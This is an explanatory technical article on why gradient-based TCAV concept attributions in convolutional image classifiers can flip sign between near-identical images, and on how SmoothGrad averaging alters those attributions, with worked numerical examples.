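# Gradient instability in TCAV concept attributions and the effect of SmoothGrad

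## What does TCAV measure, and where does the gradient enter?

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) tests whether a concept people have a word for, such as "striped", pushes a trained neural network towards a particular answer, such as "zebra". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* and tried it mainly on image classifiers. The user supplies example pictures of the concept, which need not be one of the labels the network learned. The method works without retraining or altering the network. Earlier tools mostly produced saliency maps, which mark the influential pixels, but users must work out what those pixels have in common. Kim and colleagues showed such maps to 50 people and asked how much the picture and a printed caption had each mattered to the network. The maps correctly conveyed which had mattered more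 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

TCAV depends on a gradient, which measures how the network's output responds to small changes inside it. In convolutional networks, the gradient can differ sharply between two images that look the same to a person, so the TCAV results for the individual images can differ in size or even sign. SmoothGrad, a proposed remedy, averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image.

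### The network and its gradient

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. In the first layer, each filter, a small grid of learned weights, slides over the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. This produces a map of numbers, called a channel, that shows where the filter's pattern occurs. Most networks then apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Pooling shrinks the maps by replacing each block of neighbouring positions with its maximum or average. Later layers repeat these operations on the previous layer's channels, so filters near the input tend to respond to edges and colours, and filters near the output to larger things such as heads or wheels. Finally, the network produces one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit.

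TCAV splits the network at a chosen hidden layer l. The part below the split turns an image x into a list of numbers, the activation f_l(x). A layer with 512 channels on a 14-by-14 grid of positions produces 512 × 14 × 14 = 100,352 numbers, so each image becomes a point in a space with 100,352 dimensions. The part above the split, the upper network h, turns that point into the logit of one class. Splitting at a shallow layer, near the input, leaves more of the network in h than splitting at a deep layer, near the output.

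The gradient g is a list of slopes, one for each number in the activation. Each slope is the rate at which the logit changes as that number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Adding a small vector d to the activation changes the logit by about g·d, the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. This approximation is only good for small changes because the slopes can be different at other activations.

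### From example pictures to a score

The analyst starts with two sets of images, one showing the concept (stripes, say) and one chosen at random. Kim and colleagues got sensible results from as few as 30 concept images found with a search engine. The analyst records the network's activations at layer l for every image, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the concept's side. Moving an activation along v makes it more like the activation of a striped image, as measured by the classifier.

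*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) lists several choices of classifier: a linear support vector machine (the default in the original code), logistic regression, and subtracting the mean activation of the random examples from that of the concept examples.

Nothing so far involves zebras, or the gradient. A classifier that separates the two piles well shows that the layer encodes stripes. Whether the network uses stripes to recognise zebras is another question, and Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, keep the two apart: classifier accuracy answers the one about encoding, and the gradient answers the one about use. For each zebra picture x the analyst computes

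S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [ h(f_l(x) + εv) − h(f_l(x)) ] / ε = v·g

The middle expression is the change in the zebra logit when we move the activation a tiny distance ε along v, divided by ε. Wherever h has a well-defined slope, the expression on the right gives the same number without moving the activation, because the gradient determines the slope in every direction. Kim and colleagues call S the conceptual sensitivity, and it is also called concept attribution.

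Li's textbook chapter on TCAV, *Detecting Concepts*, explains the sign of S geometrically. The gradient points in the direction that raises the logit fastest. S is positive, meaning the concept favours the class, when v lies within 90 degrees of the gradient, and negative when the angle is larger.

The last step turns many attributions into one number. With X standing for the set of zebra pictures,

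TCAV score = (number of images x in X with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in X)

A score of 0.8 means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit for 80% of the zebra pictures. A score near 1 means that the step consistently raises the logit, a score near 0 means that it consistently lowers it, and a score near 0.5 means that its effect has no consistent direction.

### Five zebras in two dimensions

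Suppose the chosen layer has only two numbers per image. The striped pictures form a round cloud centred on (4, 5), and the random pictures form an equally wide round cloud centred on (1, 1). The best boundary runs at right angles to the line joining the two centres, so v points along (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4). That vector has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives v = (0.6, 0.8). Five zebra pictures have these gradients:

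| Image | Gradient g | S = v·g | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 1.8 + 3.2 = 5.00 | + |
| B | (0.15, −0.10) | 0.09 − 0.08 = 0.01 | + |
| C | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.00 | + |
| D | (2, −2) | 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.40 | − |
| E | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.20 | − |

Three of the five attributions are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6. Image B, at +0.01, counts as much as image A, at +5. Halving A's gradient would not change the score. Changing B's first slope from 0.15 to 0.13 gives S = 0.078 − 0.080 = −0.002, and the score drops to 0.4, below neutral. The average attribution barely changes, from 1.082 to 1.080.

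Kim and colleagues noted that one could use a measure that takes size into account. Some software reports both the share of positive signs and the magnitude. *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for the widely used code library Captum, tests "striped" on 50 zebra pictures against two different random sets of images. In one middle layer, the share of positive signs is 1.0 both times, while the magnitude falls from 2.20 to 1.08. Instead of a single gradient, the tutorial uses integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path of inputs. S grows in proportion to the length of v, so attributions from two CAVs are comparable in size only if both vectors have the same length.

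The five gradients in the table differ because the upper network is not linear. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) works out the linear case. If only a weighted sum plus a constant separates the layer from the logit, the gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every image. Every zebra then gets the same S, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. This happens after the final average pooling in common architectures such as ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, where a single fully connected layer remains. The gradient there cannot be unstable, since no change to the image affects it. At earlier layers, g depends on the image because there are ReLUs and other non-linear steps between the layer and the logit.

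### CAVs in one, two and three dimensions

The activation of a convolutional layer has C channels, each with H × W positions. Kim and colleagues flatten it into one vector, so v has an entry for every channel at every position. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) calls this a 3D-CAV and compares it with two smaller kinds. A 1D-CAV is trained on activations averaged over all positions, so it has one entry per channel. A 2D-CAV is trained on activations averaged over the channels, so it has one entry per position. For the layer of 512 channels on a 14-by-14 grid, a 3D-CAV has 100,352 entries, a 1D-CAV has 512 and a 2D-CAV has 196.

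A 1D-CAV encodes whether stripes are present but not where they are, while a 3D-CAV also depends on the location and size of the striped patch. A 2D-CAV keeps location but does not distinguish between filters, which might suit a concept like "sky" but loses most of the information that separates stripes from dots. Mikriukov and colleagues found that 2D-CAVs separated concepts worst. They recommend 1D-CAVs as the default, largely because these varied least between training runs.

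The choice affects the gradient as well as the vector. With a 1D-CAV, the analyst averages each channel's gradient over all positions and takes the dot product of v with those averages. Slopes of +3 at one position and −3 at another cancel in the average, whereas a 3D-CAV can weight the two positions differently. One picture can therefore get a positive attribution from a 1D-CAV and a negative one from a 3D-CAV, even when both vectors come from the same example pictures.

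### What the significance test holds fixed

Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even if both sets are random. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues retrain the classifier that produces the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different random batch each time, and compute a TCAV score from each result. They then use a two-sided t-test, with a Bonferroni correction (a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests), to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras but was discarded because it failed this test.

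*Explaining Explainability* (2024) uses a slightly different procedure. It keeps the same concept pictures throughout, changes only the random ones, and compares the scores with those of CAVs trained on random pictures alone. It uses Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal spread in the two groups, at p < 0.01. The average score of the random CAVs is often very close to 0.5, so this usually gives much the same result as the original test. Li recommends at least ten random sets, far fewer than 500.

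A statistically significant TCAV score can still reflect a small effect. If 500 independent scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045, so the average is about 4.5 standard errors from the neutral value of 0.5. That is significant by any usual threshold, even though the directional derivative is positive for only 52% of the pictures on average. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) ran TCAV's t-test on pairs they expected to be unrelated, textures for the class "great white shark" and colours for "apron". Every pair was significant. With a permutation test, which shuffles the concept labels to generate meaningless vectors for comparison, 13% of the texture results and 5% of the colour results were significant, and none were after correction for multiple tests. Pfau and colleagues chose these controls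 by intuition, and aprons may well have typical colours that a network picks up, but that seems unlikely to explain why every pair was significant under the t-test.

The test cannot detect gradient instability. The network and the zebra pictures stay the same through all 500 retrainings, so every picture keeps its original gradient, and run j computes v_j·g with a new v_j and the same g. In the two-dimensional example, a retraining that turned v by about seven degrees, to (0.50, 0.87), would give image B an attribution of 0.075 − 0.087 = −0.012. This sign flip would change the score, so the test would take it into account. B's sign also flipped when one slope in its gradient went from 0.15 to 0.13, but retraining cannot reveal that flip, because the test never recomputes the gradient on a slightly altered picture.

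So a change in either v or g can change S = v·g. Mikriukov and colleagues use the term "stability of concept retrieval" for the vector and "stability of concept attribution" for the effect of an unstable gradient on S. Wenkmann and Garreau concentrate on how v varies with the random pictures, and Aslam and colleagues on how the choice of classifier affects the spread of TCAV scores. The statistical model of Schnoor and colleagues treats both the CAV and the image as random, but each image is a fresh draw from the class, such as another zebra, rather than the same image with a little noise added.

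An attribution is stable if it barely moves when something irrelevant changes, such as the choice of random pictures or noise too faint to see, and faithful if it agrees with what the network does when the concept itself changes. Stability of either kind does not guarantee faithfulness, since a procedure that returned +1 for every image would be perfectly stable but worthless. Checking faithfulness requires an intervention. Kim and colleagues did this with the captioned pictures they had shown to their 50 participants. They trained four networks on zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were wrong at different rates, then measured accuracy on pictures without captions to see which networks had relied on the text. For cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores followed those accuracies closely. Those scores describe whole classes, and attributions for single images have done worse. Pfau and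 colleagues trained a network on lymph-node images in which cancerous tissue had raised contrast. They then shifted the contrast of test images by 3%, which a person would hardly notice, and compared the change in each prediction with the image's gradient-based attribution for contrast. The rank correlation was −0.09, indistinguishable from chance. It was 0.85 when they instead took a step of fixed length along v and ran the upper network again.

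## Why can the gradient change sharply between nearly identical images?

A small change to an image normally makes only a small change to the activation f_l(x) and to the logit, but the logit's gradient can still change sharply. Similarly, a path over the ridge of a roof is continuous, but its slope changes suddenly from uphill to downhill at the ridge.

### Regions with a constant gradient

A ReLU has slope 1 when its input is positive and slope 0 when its input is negative. Backpropagation, which computes the gradient by working backwards from the logit one layer at a time, therefore treats each ReLU as a gate. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, write the rule in this form: the gradient passes through unchanged where the ReLU's output is positive and becomes zero everywhere else. If the upper network h has K layers of weights, each followed by ReLUs, and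 then a final weighted sum, the gradient at layer l is

g = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ … W_Kᵀ D_K w

W_k holds the weights of the k-th layer above the split, and w holds the weights of the final sum. The ᵀ means the gradient runs through the layer's weights in reverse. D_k has a 1 for every open gate in that layer and a 0 for every closed one. The weights don't change after training, so two images get different gradients only if they open different gates above layer l. The activations that open the same gates form a region where g is constant. At the border between two regions, a gate opens or closes and g jumps.

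The two-number layer from the zebra example, with v = (0.6, 0.8), is enough to show the effect. Suppose the upper network computes the zebra logit as

h(a) = ReLU(a₁ + a₂) − 3 · ReLU(a₂ − 5)

Two nearly identical images land on either side of the line a₂ = 5:

| Activation | Second gate | Logit | Gradient g | S = v·g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4.99) | closed | 8.99 | (1, 1) | +1.4 |
| (4, 5.01) | open | 8.98 | (1, −2) | −1.0 |

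The logit differs by only 0.01 between the two images, but the concept attribution goes from clearly positive to clearly negative. Both attributions are correct as slopes, but the first applies only to steps along v shorter than 0.0125, because a longer step crosses the line and the logit then starts to fall.

This happens more often when the borders between regions are closer together. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) cite a result of Montúfar and colleagues that the number of regions can grow exponentially with a network's depth but only polynomially with its width. They add that the number of jumps in the gradient grows with the number of regions.

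Some newer networks replace the ReLU with a smooth curve such as GELU or SiLU, which removes the jumps in the gradient. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) classifies EfficientNet and several vision transformers as smooth, ResNet101 as piecewise linear, and MobileNetV4 as a mix of the two. A continuous gradient can still change fast. If a smooth curve rounded off the kink in the example over a width of 0.02, S would change continuously, but it would still go from +1.4 to −1.0 between the same two images.

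Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, plotted such changes in the gradient of a real image classifier. They gradually added one fixed pattern of random noise, with standard deviation 0.01, to a photograph. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The final picture looked the same as the original, and the network classified every picture along the way correctly. For one pixel, they recorded the derivatives of the class score with respect to its red, green and blue values, each as a fraction of the largest entry in the whole gradient. All three fractions changed considerably along the path, so the fluctuations were not limited to negligible entries.

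The plot covers only the gradient at the input, for one pixel of one photograph. At the input, the whole network lies above the split, which for TCAV is the extreme case of a shallow layer. Smilkov and colleagues only conjectured that fluctuating derivatives cause the speckle in saliency maps, and they asked for further evidence. Two years later, Kim, Seo and colleagues complained that researchers had built many attribution methods on this explanation without rigorously checking it.

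### Max-pooling picks a winner

Max-pooling outputs only the largest value in each block, so backpropagation passes the entire gradient to that value's position and zero to the others.

Suppose a max-pooling layer receives a 2-by-2 block with the values 0.50, 0.49, 0.20 and 0.10, and the logit rises by 3 for each unit increase in the pooled value. The gradient over the block is (3, 0, 0, 0). If the first value drops to 0.48, the pooled value only falls from 0.50 to 0.49, but the gradient becomes (0, 3, 0, 0). With average pooling, the gradient would be 0.75 at every position in both cases.

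The switch's effect on TCAV depends on the kind of CAV. Directly below the pooling step, the switch leaves a 1D-CAV's attribution unchanged, because the gradient's average over positions stays the same. With a 3D-CAV whose entries for the two positions are 0.02 and −0.01, the block's contribution to S goes from +0.06 to −0.03. Further down, the 1D-CAV's attribution can change too, because the gradient from the newly selected position passes back through different ReLU gates.

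In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured how max-pooling affects the gradient. They treated the gradient as an image and used a Fourier transform to split it into coarse patterns (low frequencies) and fine ones that alternate between neighbouring positions (high frequencies). They averaged the strength of each frequency over 1,000 images and all directions, then fitted a straight line to strength against frequency. A steeply falling line means the gradient varies smoothly across the image, while a nearly flat one means it contains a lot of fine alternation.

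In a ResNet50, the line became flatter at each downsampling step on the way back from the prediction to the input, and a checkerboard appeared in the gradient. An untrained ResNet50 behaved much the same, so the pattern comes from the architecture rather than from training. The fine patterns were much weaker with average pooling, but that version also replaced the strided convolutions, which skip positions, with average pooling. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of max-pooling. VGG16 has no strided convolutions, so it isolates the effect of pooling better. There too, the fine patterns increased sharply at each max-pooling step, and average pooling reduced them. Moving the pooling window one position at a time, so that the map does not shrink, also weakened them. Moving it four positions instead of two made little difference.

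These measurements describe how uneven one gradient is across positions, not how much it changes between images. Muzellec and colleagues also measured the change between images, as the distance between an image's saliency map and the map of the same image with random noise added. On 1,280 ImageNet photographs, the ResNet50's vanilla gradient scored 0.67, which fell to 0.53 after they filtered out the high frequencies. This suggests that the fine patterns account for some of the instability but not most of it. Part of the fall may occur only because filtering also shrinks the gradient. The same filter slightly worsened the score of integrated gradients, from 0.72 to 0.76.

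### Strided convolution and the checkerboard

Many networks shrink their maps with a stride-2 convolution, in which the filter moves two positions at a time instead of one. Neighbouring positions then meet different weights. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give a minimal example: a 16-by-16 image of ones and the 2-by-2 filter

| | |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 |

With stride 2, the filter covers the image in 64 separate blocks, and each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights. The gradient of the summed output is +1 at three pixels of every block and −1 at the fourth, which gives a checkerboard of 192 positive and 64 negative entries. With stride 1, each pixel away from the edge would be multiplied by all four weights, so its gradient would be 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. The problem remains with larger filters. For example, a 3-by-3 filter with stride 2 covers some pixels once, some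 twice and some four times.

This checkerboard is the same for every image because a convolution is linear, so on its own it makes the gradient uneven but not unstable. It adds to instability when gates in later layers open or close, because the changed gradient is then backpropagated in this uneven pattern. The unevenness directly affects a 3D-CAV, while a 1D-CAV averages it to (192 − 64)/256 = 0.5.

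Herdt and colleagues tried three ways to remove the checkerboard from gradients at hidden layers, which is where TCAV takes them. They left the first strided convolution in each network alone and changed the later ones:

- The backward hook leaves the network's predictions untouched. It makes four copies of the gradient, shifted by zero or one position in each direction, and averages them.
- The forward hook changes the predictions too, by running each strided convolution on four shifted copies of its input and averaging the outputs.
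- The bilinear surrogate replaces each strided convolution with two ordinary convolutions and a smooth shrinking step between them, trained to reproduce the original output.

Roughness here is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values, computed after rescaling the maps to remove differences in overall scale. For the plain gradient, averaged over four networks, roughness fell by 12.6% with the surrogate, 19.5% with the backward hook and 21.8% with the forward hook. The surrogate hardly changed ResNet34's accuracy on ImageNet, which went from 73.29% to 73.12%, but the forward hook cut it to 53.25%.

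Smoother maps did not turn out to be more faithful. Herdt and colleagues used two common tests. The deletion test removes pixels in order of their claimed importance and tracks the predicted probability, so a lower score is better. The insertion test adds pixels to a blurred image in the same order, and a higher score is better. They report the comparison for DeepLift, an attribution method that measures differences from a baseline image, averaged over hidden layers of three ImageNet networks:

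| Repair | Change in insertion score (higher is better) | Change in deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear surrogate | +2.14% | +11.8% |
| Backward hook | +0.84% | +16.2% |
| Forward hook | −7.02% | +44.2% |

The backward hook row is the most informative because the hook leaves the network being explained unchanged. Insertion barely changed and deletion got clearly worse. Herdt and colleagues suggest that strided convolution makes some pixels matter more than others, so a map that spreads importance evenly misrepresents the network. Their small example supports this. The backward hook would give every pixel a slope of (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, but brightening the fourth pixel of a block lowers the output, so the smoothed gradient has the wrong sign for a quarter of the image.

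### How much of the fine pattern is noise?

Researchers disagree about this. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes the abrupt variations as often meaningless artefacts of piecewise linearity. Muzellec and colleagues have evidence that supports this view. They used the gradient to predict how the network's output would change after a slight change to the image, and the predictions were nearly as good when they filtered the high frequencies out of the gradient. Predictions from gradients made of zeros, noise or shuffled entries were worse. Filtering also raised the vanilla gradient's faithfulness, which they define as the insertion score minus the deletion score, from 0.18 to 0.28, but they had chosen the cut-off frequency to maximise that measure on different images. SmoothGrad reached only 0.23 without the filter, although its stability score of 0.22 was far better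 than the vanilla gradient's 0.67 (lower is better).

Kim, Seo and colleagues replaced the top-left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, with a 10-by-10 patch of random pixels, and trained a network on the result. The patch carried no information about the class, yet the trained network's gradient there was not zero. They concluded that saliency maps can be untruthful, which seems too strong, because a patch can be useless for the task and still affect the logit. If changing those pixels changes the logit a little, a nonzero gradient there is accurate.

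Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, 2025) argue that ReLU networks sometimes do rely on individual pixels, and that smoothing an explanation by substituting a simpler model makes it less faithful. This fits Herdt and colleagues' deletion scores. Muzellec and colleagues' results need not contradict it, because they measured the gradient at the input, after patterns from every downsampling step had accumulated, and they tuned the amount of smoothing. The hidden-layer results are more relevant to TCAV, and they give a reason to doubt that everything a smoothing method removes is noise.

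### Why depth makes it worse

In a wide network, switching a single gate usually changes the gradient only a little. Balduzzi and colleagues derived this for a network with one input number, one hidden layer of N ReLUs and random weights of variance 1/N. As the input increases, gates open one after another, and each adds its weight to the slope. With N = 200, the slope typically changes by 1/√200, or about 0.07, at each gate. The slope therefore drifts like a random walk, and inputs close together have similar slopes.

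The slope varies more erratically in deeper networks. Balduzzi and colleagues built networks of different depths with 200 ReLUs per layer and computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2, about 0.016 apart. With 24 layers, the slopes looked like white noise, in which the value at one input is unrelated to the value at the next. A 50-layer residual network fell between a shallow network and the 24-layer one. Residual networks such as ResNet50 have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that some of the signal bypasses the layer.

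The explanation comes from counting paths. In a ReLU network, the slope of the output with respect to one unit is a sum over all the paths that lead from that unit to the output. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it, provided that every gate on the path is open. Balduzzi and colleagues assume a "typical" pair of inputs: each input opens half the gates in every layer, and a quarter of the gates are open for both. Over L layers, a fraction (1/2)^L of the paths is open for one input and a fraction (1/4)^L for both. With random weights, different paths are uncorrelated, so only the shared ones make the two gradients alike. The correlation between the gradients is

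(1/4)^L / (1/2)^L = 1/2^L

where L is the number of layers between the unit and the output. A shallow layer has a larger L than a deep one, so its gradients should have less in common.

A skip connection keeps one route open whichever gates are closed. In a residual network without further adjustments, each layer therefore multiplies the correlation by 3/4 instead of 1/2. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread, slows the decline much further, so that the correlation after L layers is roughly 1/(β√L). Here β is a factor that multiplies each layer's contribution before the skip connection adds it.

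| Layers to the output, L | Plain network | Residual | Residual with batch normalisation, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.32 | about 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.00002 | 0.01 | about 0.25 |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | about 0.1 |

Reducing β to 0.1 raises the correlation at 100 layers to 0.7. (The short formula would give 1, because it only holds when β²L is large.)

The theorems cover untrained, fully connected networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues also tested untrained convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers, comparing first-layer gradients for batches of 256 CIFAR-10 images. The similarities between gradients faded quickly with depth in the plain networks but were still visible at 50 layers in the residual networks. They expect training to reduce the effect but don't say by how much. Mikriukov and colleagues did find more gradient instability in the shallow layers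 of trained networks.

A more serious limit for TCAV is that the theorems concern typical pairs, such as two unrelated photographs. Two nearly identical images share far more than half of their open gates, but the same counting extends to them. If a fraction p of the gates open for one image are also open for the other in every layer, the correlation in a plain network is p^L. With p = 0.95, it is 0.81 for L = 4, 0.44 for L = 16 and 0.08 for L = 50. So images that share 95% of their open gates can still have quite different gradients if enough layers lie above the split. One has to measure p for a given amount of noise in a given trained network.

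### When a concept attribution changes sign

Let g be the gradient for an image and g + Δg the gradient for a nearly identical one. The CAV stays the same, so the new attribution is

v·(g + Δg) = v·g + v·Δg

The attribution changes sign only if v·Δg has the opposite sign to v·g and is larger in magnitude. Mikriukov and colleagues warned of this worst case, in which an unstable gradient turns a positive attribution negative.

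Only the part of Δg that lies along v changes S. Among the five zebras in the earlier example, image D had g = (2, −2) and S = −0.40. Adding (8, −6) to its gradient would make the gradient several times longer but leave S unchanged, because (8, −6) is at right angles to v = (0.6, 0.8). Adding (0.3, 0.4), a change of length 0.5, would raise S by 0.50 and flip its sign, from −0.40 to +0.10. An analyst who measures only the size of the gradient change can therefore overestimate or underestimate its effect on S for a particular concept.

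The larger the original attribution, the larger the gradient change needed to flip its sign. Since v has length 1, v·Δg can never exceed the length of Δg, so no change shorter than |S| can flip the sign. Image A, with g = (3, 4) and S = 5, would need a change at least as long as its whole gradient. Image D needs a change with a component of just over 0.40 along v, about 14% of its gradient's length. Flips should therefore be most common for concepts that have little effect on the class, because their attributions are already close to zero. Schnoor and colleagues make the same point about small fluctuations in the CAV.

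The path-counting model gives a rough estimate of how often attributions could change sign between images. In an untrained network, the attributions for any fixed v average zero over the random weights. If they also follow a normal distribution, two attributions with correlation ρ have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. For images that share 95% of their open gates in a plain network, this probability is about 20% with four layers above the split and about 35% with sixteen. For unrelated gradients, it is 50%. Signs should flip less often in a trained network when the concept matters to the class, because the attributions then centre on a value away from zero.

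Near the network's output, starting just before the final average pooling, Δg is always zero, as in the linear case that Aslam and colleagues worked out. On a 7-by-7 grid, the slope at every position of channel c is w_c/49 for every image, where w_c is the channel's weight in the fully connected layer, so no attribution can flip.

That guarantee requires layer l to come after the last ReLU. The deepest layer that Mikriukov and colleagues examined in ResNet50 is the third convolution of the final block, and one more ReLU follows it before the average pooling. Each slope at that layer is either zero or one fixed value, depending on whether its ReLU is off or on. No single slope can change sign, but S can, because it adds up many slopes with positive and negative weights from the CAV.

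## What does SmoothGrad do to a concept attribution?

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image, so that no single jump in the gradient determines the result. Smilkov and colleagues, who proposed it for saliency maps, considered a local average of a fluctuating gradient more meaningful than its value at one point. Computing that average exactly is intractable for an input as large as an image, so SmoothGrad estimates it from a random sample. Mikriukov and colleagues applied the method to TCAV, which takes the gradient with respect to a hidden layer's activations instead of the pixels.

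### The procedure

1. Train the CAV v as usual, on unmodified pictures, and keep it fixed.
2. Run the unmodified image x through the network and choose the output neuron to explain, such as the zebra logit.
3. Make n copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise ε_i, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value of each copy.
4. Run each copy through the network and backpropagate from the chosen neuron to layer l. This gives n gradients, g_i = ∇h(f_l(x + ε_i)).
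5. Average them to get ḡ = (g₁ + … + g_n)/n, and compute the smoothed attribution S̄ = v·ḡ.

Fixing the neuron in step 2 ensures that all n gradients are computed for the same output. With a classifier, this means using the zebra logit for every copy, even if the network would label some noisy copies "horse". An object detector predicts many boxes per image, each with its own class neurons, and noise can change which box fits the object best. Mikriukov and colleagues therefore record the neuron for the unmodified image and start every backward pass from it.

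The dot product is linear, so averaging the gradients gives the same result as averaging the attributions. In the two-number example from the previous section, the gradient was (1, 1) on one side of a border and (1, −2) on the other, with attributions of +1.4 and −1.0. If 30 of 50 noisy copies land on the first side and 20 on the second, the average gradient is (1, −0.2), which gives S̄ = 0.6 − 0.16 = 0.44. Averaging the attributions also gives (30 × 1.4 − 20 × 1.0)/50 = 0.44.

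Taking the sign is not linear, so the result can depend on whether it is done before or after averaging. Suppose 29 noisy copies of an image have an attribution of +1 and 21 have −2. The average is (29 − 42)/50 = −0.26. The TCAV score uses the sign of this average, so the image counts against the concept even though 58% of its noisy copies have positive attributions.

Code written for saliency maps can introduce another error by taking absolute values of the gradients, which removes the signs that a concept attribution needs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, first defines SmoothGrad as an average of absolute gradients, and Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values made clearer pictures on ImageNet. In the two-number example, absolute values would turn the average gradient into (1, 1.4) and the attribution into 1.72 instead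 of 0.44. A simple test is to apply the code after the final average pooling, where the gradient is constant and SmoothGrad must return the vanilla attribution exactly.

### Smoothing a kink

The analyst can also add the noise directly to the activation f_l(x) instead of the image. The result then has an exact description. Averaging the gradient of h over Gaussian noise gives the same answer as averaging h itself and then taking the gradient:

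E[∇h(a + ε)] = ∇h_σ(a), where h_σ(a) = E[h(a + ε)]

E is the average over the noise, and h_σ is the smoothed upper network. Its output at a is the average logit over noisy activations centred on a. Sarpong and Commey state this identity for a whole network and its input, provided the gradient grows no faster than a polynomial. ReLU networks meet that condition, and the same argument applies to h alone. The identity fails for absolute gradients, whose average is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

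Consider a layer with a single number a, and let

h(a) = a − 3 · ReLU(a − 1)

The logit rises with slope 1 until a = 1 and then falls with slope −2. The CAV points towards larger a, so the attribution equals the slope. With noise, a + ε exceeds 1 with probability Φ((a − 1)/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The smoothed slope is therefore

S̄(a) = 1 · (1 − Φ) − 2 · Φ = 1 − 3Φ((a − 1)/σ)

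Two similar images have activations on either side of the kink:

| Noise σ | S̄ at a = 0.9 | S̄ at a = 1.1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (vanilla) | +1.00 | −2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | +0.52 | −1.52 | 2.05 |
| 0.3 | −0.11 | −0.89 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | −0.26 | −0.74 | 0.48 |

Smoothing narrows the gap between the two images' attributions. It also changes the sign of the attribution at a = 0.9, which is positive for σ below about 0.23 and negative above it. At σ = 0.5 the two attributions have the same sign, but only because the one at a = 0.9 has switched.

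Both signs at a = 0.9 are correct, because they describe steps of different lengths. The logit is 0.9 at a = 0.9, rises to 1.0 at a = 1, then falls to 0.9 at a = 1.05 and 0.7 at a = 1.15. A step along v therefore raises the logit if it is shorter than 0.15 and lowers it if it is longer. The smoothed slope reflects the short steps when σ is small and the longer ones when σ is large. As σ grows without limit, the smoothed slope approaches −0.5 at every activation, which makes the attribution perfectly stable but leaves it with no information about the individual image.

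Smoothing also moves the point where the sign changes. The vanilla slope changes sign at a = 1, while the smoothed slope crosses zero at about a = 1 − 0.43σ, which is 0.785 for σ = 0.5. Two images with activations of 0.78 and 0.79 both have a vanilla attribution of +1, but their smoothed attributions are +0.010 and −0.012, so SmoothGrad has created a sign flip between them. The new flip is small because smoothed attributions change gradually, which means two close neighbours with opposite signs must both be near zero. But the TCAV score depends only on the sign of each attribution, so a small flip affects it as much as a large one.

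### Noise on the image

Mikriukov and colleagues add the noise to the image, as in the procedure above. Before the noise reaches layer l, the lower layers amplify it in some channels and damp it in others. They also make it correlated between neighbouring positions, because the filters at those positions cover some of the same pixels.

Noise can also shift the average activation. A ReLU whose input is exactly zero outputs zero on the clean image. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to that input, the ReLU removes the negative half, and its average output rises to 0.04. Edge-detecting filters may likewise start to respond to the grain that noise adds to a clear sky. Such a shift can matter as much as the spread. In the example with the kink, noise of σ = 0.1 centred on a = 0.9 gave a smoothed slope of +0.52. If the noise also raised a by 0.1 on average, the noisy copies would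 be centred on the kink, and the smoothed slope would be 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5.

With image noise, the average gradient may not be the gradient of any function of the activation. One reason is that different images can have the same activation. For example, a max-pooling step outputs 0.50 for both (0.50, 0.49) and (0.50, 0.10). With independent noise of 0.1 added to each value, the average output rises to about 0.55 for the first pair but stays at about 0.50 for the second. The noisy copies of the two images therefore sample different parts of h and can have different average gradients. A function has only one gradient at each point, so no function of the activation can have both.

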